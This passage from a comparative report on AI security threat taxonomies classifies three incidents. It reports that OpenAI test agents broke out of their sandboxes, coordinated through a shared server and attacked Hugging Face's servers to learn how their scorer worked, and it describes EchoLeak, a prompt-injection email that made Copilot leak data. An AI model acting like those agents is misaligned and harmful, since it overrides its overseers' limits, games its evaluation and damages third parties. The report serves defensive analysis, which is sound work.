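The list offers little protection against prompt injection. A supplier can name its filters under "security controls", but that doesn't show how many attacks they stop. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group itself warns that an SBOM for AI is not enough without tools such as vulnerability scanners.

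The working group considered adding an element for how much a system may decide on its own, which would help companies assess the damage from a compromise, but left it out, partly because countries may regulate autonomy differently. This is unfortunate for agents, because the shoe shop's assistant could have the same bill of materials whether its refund limit was €50 or €2,000. The list should at least show the assistant's connection to the payment service.

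The 50 elements are voluntary and supplement the general SBOM elements. In July, CISA and agencies from several other countries updated the general list in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The new edition replaces a 2021 American list and also applies to AI software, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*.

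### Agreement and shared authorship

The Dutch, British and international texts agree on most of the basics. They advise organisations to plan for security from the start, check suppliers, know where data came from, and keep using conventional security measures.

The guidance differs more in form and in how it assigns responsibility. AIVD rejected checklists, whereas ETSI's standard has 72 numbered provisions. The 2023 guidelines place most of the responsibility on providers, while ETSI's standard divides it among developers, operators and custodians. ANSSI's 2024 guide rules out critical actions without human control, but ETSI's standard only recommends building in the means for human oversight.

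Many of the same agencies worked on the joint texts:

| Agency | 2023 guidelines | ANSSI-led analysis, 2025 | G7 elements, May 2026 | General SBOM, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANSSI (France) | Yes | Led | Yes | Yes |
| BSI (Germany) | Yes | Yes | Co-led | Yes |
| ACN (Italy) | Yes | Yes | Co-led | Yes |
| NCSC (Britain) | Led | Yes | Yes | No |
| CISA (United States) | Co-led | No | Yes | Led |
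| Dutch agencies | No | AIVD and the Dutch NCSC | No | Dutch NCSC |
| ENISA | No | No | No | No |

Agencies often influenced texts they did not sign. AIVD based its principles partly on the British NCSC's earlier advice on machine learning. The reading list in the 2023 guidelines includes ENISA's FAICP and BSI's AIC4, and the British code also cites both agencies.

Shared authorship therefore explains much of the agreement, including all the agreement between the British code and the European standard, which are essentially one text. It probably doesn't explain all the rest, because much of the advice is ordinary security practice applied to models. Specialists would likely have recommended access controls and supplier checks without consulting each other.

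A company that has implemented ETSI's standard would gain little from working through the 2023 guidelines as well.

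## European and US threat categories compared

Alongside the schemes of ENISA, BSI and ANSSI, a security team in Europe is likely to encounter three American ones, from NIST, MITRE and OWASP, which group the same attacks differently.

### Three American schemes

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy of attacks, numbered AI 100-2. It sorts attacks first by the attacker's goal: making a system unavailable, making it produce wrong results (integrity), or extracting confidential information (privacy). For generative AI it adds a fourth goal, getting around the restrictions the owner has put on a model. It then classifies attacks by whether they happen in training or deployment, what the attacker controls and how much the attacker knows. Someone who can only query a model, for example, is in a weaker position than someone who can edit its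 training data. An index numbers 23 attacks under five headings, one for each goal and one for supply-chain attacks. The March 2025 edition appears to be the latest, since the OECD's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a database entry updated in May, still describes it.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is a catalogue of what attackers do at each step. It lists 16 tactics, which are the attacker's immediate aims, such as getting into a system or stealing data, and the techniques for achieving each one. Fourteen of the tactics come from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. The other two are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS* counts about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in the May 2026 release. MITRE published another release in July. In one case study, Microsoft's testers queried a model that approved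 requests for cloud resources until they could build a copy. They searched the copy for inputs it got wrong, then used those to make the original approve requests it should have refused. Microsoft was testing its own model in this case, although CyberDefenders describes the case studies as real attacks.

The OWASP Top 10 ranks risks in applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) published the current edition in August and says it draws on thousands of real incidents. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* lists prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second, and excessive agency, where a model can do more than it safely should, third. The next three are supply chain risks, data or model poisoning, and unbounded consumption (uncontrolled demands on a model). The last four are misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and improper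 output handling, where software passes on a model's output without checking it. Excessive agency rose from sixth in the previous edition, which Hub France IA's *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026) summarises, while improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* says the new list reflects the growing use of agents and of models that look up documents.

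### The categories side by side

In this table, "BSI" refers to the 2025 guide to generative models, and "ANSSI" to the 2024 guide and the 2025 risk analysis together. "Exact" means the scheme has at least one category for the threat, even if under a different name. "Partial" means the scheme covers only some of the threat, or includes it in a category for something else. The marks are an interpretation, and some could reasonably be one step higher or lower.

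| Threat | ENISA 2020 | ENISA 2021 | BSI | ANSSI | NIST | ATLAS | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Exact | Exact | Exact | Exact | Exact | Exact | Partial |
| Poisoning | Exact | Exact | Exact | Exact | Exact | Exact | Exact |
| Extraction of data or models | Exact | Exact | Exact | Exact | Exact | Exact | Partial |
| Prompt injection | Missing | Missing | Exact | Partial | Exact | Exact | Exact |
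| Supply chain | Partial | Partial | Partial | Exact | Partial | Exact | Exact |
| Denial of service | Exact | Exact | Missing | Partial | Partial | Exact | Exact |
| Misuse | Missing | Missing | Exact | Missing | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Accident and outage | Exact | Partial | Partial | Partial | Missing | Missing | Partial |
| Legal and social harm | Partial | Missing | Partial | Missing | Missing | Partial | Partial |

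Poisoning is the only threat with an exact match in all seven schemes. How a scheme treats prompt injection depends more on its date than on whether it is European or American. ENISA wrote both of its lists before researchers reported indirect prompt injection in 2023, while BSI and the three American publishers have all updated their schemes since then.

NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) leaves ordinary cyberattacks to other taxonomies, which is why NIST has partial marks for supply chain and denial of service. Its only supply chain entry is a poisoned model, so it doesn't cover a malicious software package that steals passwords. It includes queries designed to exhaust a model, but not an attack that knocks out the servers the model runs on.

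OWASP's list covers only language models. It has no category for attacks such as putting a sticker on a road sign to mislead a vision model, although prompt injection also manipulates a model's input. The previous edition treated model theft as one possible result of unbounded consumption, so extraction was split between two categories.

ATLAS includes deepfakes and phishing but treats them as steps in a larger attack. MITRE also counts lost confidence in an AI system as harm, but only if an attacker caused it.

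### What each scheme sorts

Most of these differences arise because the publishers classified different things. In 2020 ENISA classified causes of harm and linked them to assets, so its list includes floods, which can destroy servers. NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, which leaves out events such as floods that have no attacker.

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by goal, so one attack can appear in several places. Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy, because a hidden instruction in an email could stop an assistant from working, falsify its summary or leak other emails. Indirect prompt injection has the same number in all three places, but model poisoning has a different number under each of availability, integrity and supply chain. A company that counted incidents by number would therefore group all indirect prompt injections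 together but split model poisoning three ways. NIST also warns on the taxonomy's web page of an error on the page where the index begins.

In ATLAS, an attack is usually a chain of entries. The Microsoft test involved access to a model, preparation on a copy and finally a manipulated input. NIST has a category for copying a model, but Vassilev and colleagues note that copying is often a step towards another attack. A chain is more useful for detection than a single category, because defenders can check whether they would notice each step. Microsoft's testers had to send many queries before they could fool the model, and monitoring might have caught them at that point.

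OWASP lists flaws in applications as well as attacks. If the shoe shop's refund assistant can pay any sum to any card, it has what OWASP calls excessive agency, even if no fraudster has ever contacted the shop. NIST's taxonomy covers this flaw only when somebody exploits it. The flaw is equally dangerous whether an attacker manipulates the model or the model makes a mistake, so OWASP's list partly covers accidents. Misinformation, another OWASP category, also needs no attacker.

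BSI groups risks by whether they arise from ordinary use, misuse or an attack, so its categories can cover both invented answers and malware. They could also cover denial of service, so the lack of a separate risk for it seems to be an omission. ANSSI's 2024 classes depend largely on the phase in which an attack happens, and its 2025 scenarios on how an attacker gets in or what goes wrong. Prompt injection can come from a user's query or from text in a retrieved document, so it fits the scenarios better than the classes.

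A company therefore cannot convert a list of risks from one scheme to another by renaming them. "Excessive agency" has no counterpart in NIST's index because it describes the application before an attack. A NIST entry such as indirect prompt injection may correspond to several steps in ATLAS.

### One term, two meanings

Several terms appear in more than one scheme with different meanings.

| Term | One meaning | Another meaning |
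|---|---|---|
| Misuse | BSI: using a working model for a harmful purpose | NIST: getting round the restrictions on a model |
| Privacy | GDPR: protection of information about people | NIST: protection of any confidential information, including a model's parameters |
| Evasion | ENISA, 2021: a small change to the input causes a large change in the output | BSI: also includes prompt injection |
| Defense evasion | MITRE: avoiding detection by security software that uses AI | Hub France IA: bypassing the measures that protect an AI system |
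| Elevation of privilege | ENISA, 2020: finding out a model's parameters or what was in its training data | MITRE, as "privilege escalation": gaining higher-level permissions |
| Membership inference | NIST: finding out whether a record was in the training data | OWASP's separate list for machine learning, as Hub France IA summarises it: manipulating training data so that a model exposes sensitive information |

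BSI and NIST define misuse differently, so the same act can be misuse under one definition and not the other. Suppose a criminal writes phishing emails with a freely available model that has no restrictions. This is misuse under BSI's definition, but under NIST's it is not an attack on the model, because there were no restrictions to bypass.

The term "privacy" is more likely to cause confusion in Europe, where companies associate it with the GDPR. NIST's taxonomy classes copying a wind power forecasting model as a privacy attack, even if the model contains no personal data. It has no entry for an electricity supplier using household meter readings for advertising, which ENISA's case study lists as a threat. Vassilev and colleagues note that "confidentiality" is the more common term in traditional cybersecurity, but that machine learning researchers tend to use "privacy" to cover confidentiality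 as well. A data protection officer who used NIST's privacy heading as a checklist would miss the unlawful advertising while spending time on stolen model weights.

MITRE uses "defense evasion" for an attacker who gets past a malware detector that uses AI, whereas Hub France IA uses it for an attacker who gets past the defences around an AI system. MITRE also has a separate technique, "Evade AI Model", which is closer to what ENISA means by evasion. "Evasion under ATLAS" could therefore refer to either the "defense evasion" tactic or the "Evade AI Model" technique, so a report should give the identifier.

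### Breadth and practical use

Some evidence supports the impression that the European schemes are broader and the American ones more practical. ENISA's 2020 map covers earthquakes and breaches of contract, and the FAICP treats bias as a threat. All four European columns show at least partial coverage of accidents and outages, while the NIST and ATLAS columns show none.

MITRE has also put more work into tools. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that its team wrote code to simulate prompt injection against company chatbots. They plan to add such simulations to Caldera, MITRE's program for rehearsing cyberattacks. In slides on the 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev said the new index would help companies build products that check compliance.

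But the table shows that breadth varies as much within Europe as between Europe and the United States, not that European schemes are generally broader. OWASP is the only column without a "missing", and ENISA's 2021 list has three. This difference partly reflects the choice of rows and the generous definition of "partial", since a single entry on misinformation is a very incomplete treatment of social harm.

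NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a stronger counterexample. It covers fairness, accountability and safety, and ENISA drew on it when widening its own approach in the FAICP. NIST covers attacks in AI 100-2 and the wider risks in the framework, whereas ENISA's FAICP covers both. Comparing the FAICP with AI 100-2 alone makes the American approach look narrow because it leaves out those wider risks.

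The American schemes are not always more practical than the European ones. BSI's matrix matches countermeasures to risks and shows who should carry them out. ANSSI tells companies which model formats to use and which to ban. At NIST, Vassilev and colleagues describe defences and their weaknesses but do not recommend how much risk to accept, because they think that depends on the organisation and the use. A small firm that wanted instructions would get more from ANSSI than from NIST.

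The clearest difference is how often the frameworks are updated. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month. Cunningham and Dotter report that its partners helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and 20 case studies in the phase of work that ended in April 2026. In July, MITRE added a technique in which an attacker changes the template that a model file uses to assemble its prompts. The attacker can then insert hidden instructions without changing the model's parameters, so checking only the parameters would not reveal the attack. ENISA's 2020 map still has no entry for prompt injection. BSI published three editions of its guide in less than two years, but none since January 2025.

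Frequent revision makes a list harder to cite if the numbering also changes. Number 3 on OWASP's list was supply chain in the previous edition and is excessive agency in the 2026 edition. BSI's risk R25 also changed meaning. A contract that requires protection against "OWASP number 3" therefore needs to state the year. CyberDefenders notes that ATLAS techniques have stable identifiers, which makes them easier to use in contracts and incident records.

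MITRE also labels each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realised. "Realised" means that attackers have used the technique in a real incident. The labels roughly indicate which threats are more than theoretical, which ENISA's lists do not. MITRE rates training data poisoning as realised, whereas ANSSI knew of no such incident in generative AI as of February 2026. Both statements can be true if they cover different systems. MITRE's category includes predictive AI, and its case studies include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that predates modern language models and learned abusive language from its users in 2016.

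However, the "realised" label does not show how often a technique is used. One successful attack ten years ago could be enough for a technique to receive it, so a company should not treat every technique with that label as an urgent risk.

### Who borrows from whom

European agencies have borrowed a good deal from American ones. In a 2021 report, ENISA took examples of conventional controls from NIST's SP 800-53. The report's executive summary instead names NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a different document, so the annex is the more reliable source for tracing a control. ENISA later drew on NIST for the properties of trustworthy AI, and it also cites ATLAS. BSI followed NIST when it replaced "adversarial attacks" with "evasion attacks" in its guide.

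US publications borrow less from European ones. The best example is the 2023 guidelines from CISA and Britain's NCSC, whose reading list includes ENISA's FAICP and BSI's AIC4. This is a weak form of borrowing, since a publisher can recommend a document without using its categories. NIST's taxonomy cites the British NCSC's principles for machine learning, and one of its six authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute. In describing its 2026 list, OWASP says it maps the risks to NIST, ATLAS and CWE (a catalogue of software weaknesses), but names no European scheme.

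One likely reason for the imbalance is that American catalogues were already widely used for ordinary computer security. ENISA could add machine learning controls to SP 800-53, and MITRE could build on ATT&CK. A company that records attacks with ATT&CK has little reason to adopt an unrelated European list for its AI systems.

The labels "European" and "American" describe the frameworks' publishers more accurately than their contributors. Of the 16 organisations that Cunningham and Dotter thank for work on ATLAS, four are European: Siemens, Sopra Steria, Lloyds Banking Group and Standard Chartered. The project behind the Top 10 describes itself as a global community, and OWASP (2026) puts its membership at more than 30,000.

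### Published comparisons

CyberDefenders briefly compares the three American schemes and recommends ATLAS for techniques and real cases, and NIST and OWASP for vocabulary and for describing risks. The advice is sensible, but CyberDefenders overstates the overlap when it says the schemes name the same attacks from different angles. Excessive agency is not an attack, and NIST has no category for misinformation that a model produces by mistake.

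The most detailed comparison is a 137-page paper that Hub France IA and Campus Cyber published in January 2026. It summarises NIST's taxonomy, ATLAS, two OWASP lists and ANSSI's 35 recommendations, then combines the attacks from the American schemes in one taxonomy arranged by stage of the AI lifecycle. The paper omits ENISA's threats and BSI's risks, so it does not show how the European lists relate to each other. It also uses the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy, although the 2025 edition had been out for ten months.

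The authors compared ENISA's lifecycle with those of ANSSI, the OECD and the standards body ISO. They chose the OECD's seven stages, partly because ENISA's lifecycle gives little detail on maintenance and leaves out decommissioning. ANSSI's three phases were too broad for sorting attacks, but the authors placed them alongside the OECD stages so that readers could use both.

Hub France IA's simplified version sorts attacks into three groups: poisoning, evasion and oracle. It conflicts with the table above in several places.

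Hub France IA, like BSI, puts prompt injection under evasion, but its introduction describes the attack as "a poisoning of the prompt data". Evasion makes some sense because the attacker manipulates an input, and poisoning does too because the attacker may plant text in a document to do so. But the remedies differ from those for a poisoned training set, and a separate category for prompt injection avoids having to choose between the two.

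Supply-chain attacks are classified as poisoning. That category fits a downloaded model with a backdoor but is less suited to a malicious library that steals passwords and leaves the model unchanged. The table lists the supply chain separately because a company may need to check its suppliers even when no one has tampered with a model.

Hub France IA classes excessive resource consumption as an oracle attack, since the attacker sends queries to the model. ENISA lists denial of service under failure or malfunction, and NIST lists it under availability. Hub France IA groups the threat by the attacker's method, while the other two group it by effect. Grouping by effect is more useful to somebody who has to restore a service. A team that wants to limit queries may prefer Hub France IA's version, because the limit also makes the model harder to copy.

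The paper excludes design errors, bias and attacks on the legal aspects of AI systems. It describes the first two as important, but treats them as questions of ethics and robustness more than of cybersecurity. Its taxonomy would therefore cover little of what is in the last two rows of the table. It does include biased output that an attacker causes by manipulating the training data. A company would thus have to know what caused the bias to tell whether the taxonomy applied, and finding the cause is often the hardest part of the investigation.

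Hub France IA also scores each attack, which neither ENISA list does. The impact score is the average of four ratings from 1 (low) to 3 (high), for availability, integrity, confidentiality and reliability. A second score, for how easy the attack is, averages five ratings, including the time and expertise it needs. Hub France IA describes the ratings as subjective and advises organisations to adapt them.

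Averaging the four ratings can hide a severe loss. Suppose a competitor copies a company's most valuable model. The theft rates 3 for confidentiality and does not affect the other three properties. If the company rates those as 1, the average is 1.5, which rounds up to 2, or medium. If it marks them "not applicable", the formula leaves them out and the result is 3, or high. Hub France IA suggests "not applicable" for model extraction, but for confidentiality and reliability it defines a rating of 1 as no apparent effect, which means almost the same thing. Two analysts could therefore agree on the facts of the theft and still score it differently. Using the highest rating instead of the average would avoid this.

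## Three incidents classified under each scheme

This section classifies three incidents that test the categories in different ways: a tampered software package, a flaw in an office assistant and a break-in by AI agents. The classifications are this report's interpretations, not the publishers'.

### LiteLLM: a tampered package

Developers use LiteLLM, an open-source library, to connect their programs to language models from different companies. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two versions with malware added on the Python Package Index (PyPI). The malware collected passwords and keys from the computers that installed it and sent them to the attackers. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts downloads at more than 119,000.

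LiteLLM's developers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner they used on their own code. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and probably used it to steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The altered versions were online for about 40 minutes according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), but for two hours and 32 minutes according to PyPI. The longer time fits the 119,000 downloads better, because 40 minutes would mean almost 3,000 a minute, and PyPI puts the usual rate for all versions at about 1,700.

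The attackers breached the integrity of a development tool in order to breach the confidentiality of their victims' credentials.

| Scheme | Category |
|---|---|
| ENISA 2020 | Tampered machine learning libraries, under nefarious activity |
| ENISA 2021 | Compromise of application components |
| BSI | None that fits; R19 covers a poisoned model, not a malicious library |
| ANSSI | Supply-chain attack (2025 analysis) |
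| NIST | None; the only supply-chain entry is a poisoned model |
| ATLAS | Supply-chain compromise, then theft of credentials |
| OWASP | Supply chain |

A classifier could also reasonably leave LiteLLM out of every AI scheme, because the malware would have worked equally well in a charting library. The Trivy compromise also gave attackers a key to the European Commission's cloud accounts, from which they copied about 92 GB of compressed data. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, classified that breach with ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue for ordinary networks. Two breaches with the same origin could be counted in different statistics because only one involved an AI library.

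Another case from 2026 is harder to separate from model poisoning, because the victims thought they were downloading a model. In May, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) described a fake copy of an OpenAI model on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. The malware was in a separate loading script rather than in the model itself, so ANSSI's advice to use safe model formats would not have protected anyone who ran the script. The page showed 244,000 downloads, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that the attackers had almost certainly inflated the figure.

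Some of the agencies' advice would not have stopped the LiteLLM attack. ANSSI and BSI tell developers to check how old an unfamiliar package is and how many people use it. LiteLLM would have passed easily, with 15 to 20 million installations a week. ANSSI's advice to check hashes is more useful, if the company recorded the hash of an earlier version and installs only that version. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations fetched the latest version. LiteLLM's own packaged server specified exact versions and was not affected.

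PyPI also recommends waiting a set period, such as three days, before installing new releases. This would have stopped the attack, because PyPI withdrew the altered versions within three hours. The wait would also delay urgent security fixes, so companies need a way to exempt those.

These measures protect LiteLLM's users but do not address the theft of publishing credentials that caused the incident. For that, PyPI recommends credentials that expire quickly. ANSSI's advice to separate environments and accounts also helps, and LiteLLM's developers have since isolated parts of their release process. The G7 working group recommends using vulnerability scanners alongside a bill of materials for AI, but in this incident the attackers got in through a scanner. A company should therefore include its security tools when it checks its suppliers.

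### EchoLeak: an injected instruction in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that can search a company's emails, files and chats. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security reported a flaw in it, known as EchoLeak. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, explains that an outsider could use a single email to make Copilot send out confidential data, without the employee clicking on anything.

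Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time it became public in June. *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports no evidence of malicious use. EchoLeak therefore threatened the confidentiality of company data but is not known to have breached it. Its severity score of 9.3 out of 10 describes what an attacker could have done. Under MITRE's definitions, EchoLeak alone would make a technique "demonstrated" but not "realised".

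| Scheme | Category |
|---|---|
| ENISA 2020 | None; "adversarial examples" is nearest |
| ENISA 2021 | Evasion or data disclosure |
| BSI | R28 indirect prompt injection, leading to R25 extraction of chats and stored documents |
| ANSSI | Manipulation or exfiltration (2024 guide); spread through connected systems (2025 analysis) |
| NIST | Indirect prompt injection, under privacy |
| ATLAS | Prompt injection, then exfiltration |
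| OWASP | Prompt injection or disclosure of sensitive information |

Most of the disagreement here would be about whether to record the attacker's method or the result, and the choice affects what a company does next. A team that recorded EchoLeak as data disclosure might tighten access rights, but TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* notes that Copilot already had a strict permission model. The attack could use the rights of the employee who received the email, so correct permissions would have limited the loss but not prevented it.

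The attack got past Microsoft's existing filter for injected instructions and its mechanism for removing links. ANSSI's recommendation to give answers only as plain text would probably have blocked this particular route for getting data out.

EchoLeak combined insecure sources, sensitive information and a channel for leaks. Alt and colleagues warned about these three conditions in the same month that Aim Security reported EchoLeak. Willison (2025) blames the same combination in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, and had seen similar attacks on a dozen other products.

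BSI's advice to keep untrusted sources away from the model comes closest to addressing the cause, but following it would make Copilot much less useful. Customers could limit which files Copilot searched but could not redesign it, so Microsoft had to fix the flaw. This supports the view of Britain's NCSC that providers should take responsibility for their users' security.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

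In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents in environments that were supposed to be isolated, with some safeguards off to measure their full ability. Researchers from the independent evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what went wrong. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through an internal server for software packages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

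According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The incident was mainly a breach of confidentiality, but the agents also breached integrity by changing parts of Hugging Face's computing infrastructure. The main assets harmed were ordinary servers, credentials and code, not an AI model.

No outsider directed the agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, they recognised that the attack was outside their task, but most joined to find out how the test scored them. They feared that the scorer would check whether they had cheated, although OpenAI had not implemented such a check. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions. The difference hardly affects the classification, because neither motive was to harm Hugging Face. It matters more for prevention, since removing the answers from Hugging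 Face would not deter agents that wanted to understand the scorer.

Wijk and colleagues' account of the motive is probably the better evidence, because they set out to study the agents' reasoning and took no payment. But they relied heavily on AI tools to read about 1,300 very long records, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

Three categories sound as if they might fit:

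| Category | What fits | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious use of AI" (ENISA) | Hugging Face suffered an attack carried out with AI | ENISA meant use by criminals and other attackers, and OpenAI was running a test |
| "Loss of control" (ANSSI-led analysis) | The name | The scenario concerns staff who can no longer work without AI |
| "Excessive agency" (OWASP) | It needs no attacker, and the agents could use a shared server to communicate | The agents gained most of their access by exploiting flaws |

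Excessive agency fits best, but only for the start of the incident. OpenAI gave the agents access to the package server, but not to the internet or Hugging Face's systems. Extending the category to cover whatever an agent breaks into would make it much less useful for checking permissions before an attack.

ENISA's 2020 map has a more basic problem, because all its threat actors are people. The closest match for the agents is the company insider. The threat categories don't fit well either, because ENISA limited nefarious activity to "malicious acts" and unintentional damage to accidents, whereas the agents acted deliberately in order to pass a test. OpenAI could reasonably classify the incident as a malfunction of its own system, while Hugging Face classified it as nefarious activity.

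Another possible label is indirect prompt injection. Many agents read messages in which other agents asked them to help, and may have treated these as instructions. This could help explain how the attack spread, but not why the first agents began cheating before there were any messages to read.

The incident would most naturally belong in BSI's group for ordinary use, since OpenAI was using the models as it intended, but none of the nine risks in that group covers a model that attacks somebody else. NIST's taxonomy has no suitable entry either, because it is built around attackers who target AI systems. MITRE's catalogues are better for recording the break-in, because stealing credentials and moving between servers are the same steps whether a person or an agent takes them, but the catalogues do not cover why the agents took those steps.

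### Controls at OpenAI and Hugging Face

The Franco-German zero-trust principles, especially sandboxing and monitoring, would have been relevant at OpenAI. OpenAI had both, but they failed. The agents ran in separate environments that could all reach the same package server. OpenAI removed a shared password from new tests on 5 and 6 July, but on 8 July agents found another way to leave messages on the server. Individual accounts were therefore not enough. The agents needed separate servers, or a shared one where they could not leave anything for others to read.

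Monitoring raised an alarm on 27 June, well before the attack on Hugging Face. Staff traced the activity to the same kind of test and advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After another alert on 5 July, they took the compromised server offline, but the tests resumed two days later. A company could meet a requirement to monitor its agents and still make this mistake, because the weakness was in deciding how to respond to an alarm.

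At Hugging Face, the agents used leaked passwords and flaws in servers that processed uploaded data. These conventional weaknesses belong in Layer I of ENISA's FAICP. Hugging Face would have needed the same defences against human attackers, though hundreds of agents working at once left it less time to respond.

The causes of the agents' behaviour are harder to fix with security controls. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the agents for cheating and for probing their surroundings. The test also contained 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved and that were probably impossible. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, and removing them would probably have prevented much of the cheating. Faulty test tasks are a data quality problem, which BSI's AIC4 covers, but an auditor checking the data for a cloud service would be unlikely to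 expect one to lead to a break-in at another company.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from one of its commercial products cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure to less than 1% of the test level. This suggests the setting matters a great deal, but the figure comes from OpenAI itself, and Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how effective safeguards are.

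ENISA has suggested EU-wide benchmarks with simulated attacks. Whoever runs them would have to contain the models at least as well as OpenAI tried to in this incident.

### Designing a larger test

A single incident is enough to reveal a gap in a scheme. EchoLeak has no proper place in ENISA's 2020 map, and none of the seven schemes has a category that covers both how OpenAI's agents behaved and what they did to Hugging Face. But three incidents cannot show how common such gaps are or which scheme is best. A scheme that fitted only half of all incidents would still fit all three in a random sample one time in eight, and these three were not chosen at random. They are unusually well documented, and the Hugging Face case is interesting because it is hard to classify.

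The comparison also favours the newer schemes, because OWASP's current list came out after all three incidents, while ENISA compiled its map more than four years before the earliest.

A larger test would need perhaps 100 incidents, drawn at random from a register that includes failed attacks and accidents as well as famous breaches. It should use the edition of each scheme current when the incident happened. At least two people should classify every incident independently, following rules agreed beforehand on whether to record the method or the result, and whose point of view to take. If they agreed on 80 of the 100 incidents, the true rate of agreement would probably lie between about 72% and 88%, which is precise enough to distinguish a clear scheme from a confusing one.

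Testing the controls would be harder because researchers would need to know which ones each organisation had in place, including organisations that resisted the same attack. For LiteLLM, they could compare companies that pinned their package versions with companies that did not. They cannot make a similar comparison for the Hugging Face break-in until more laboratories publish records of tests in which the agents stayed inside the test environment.
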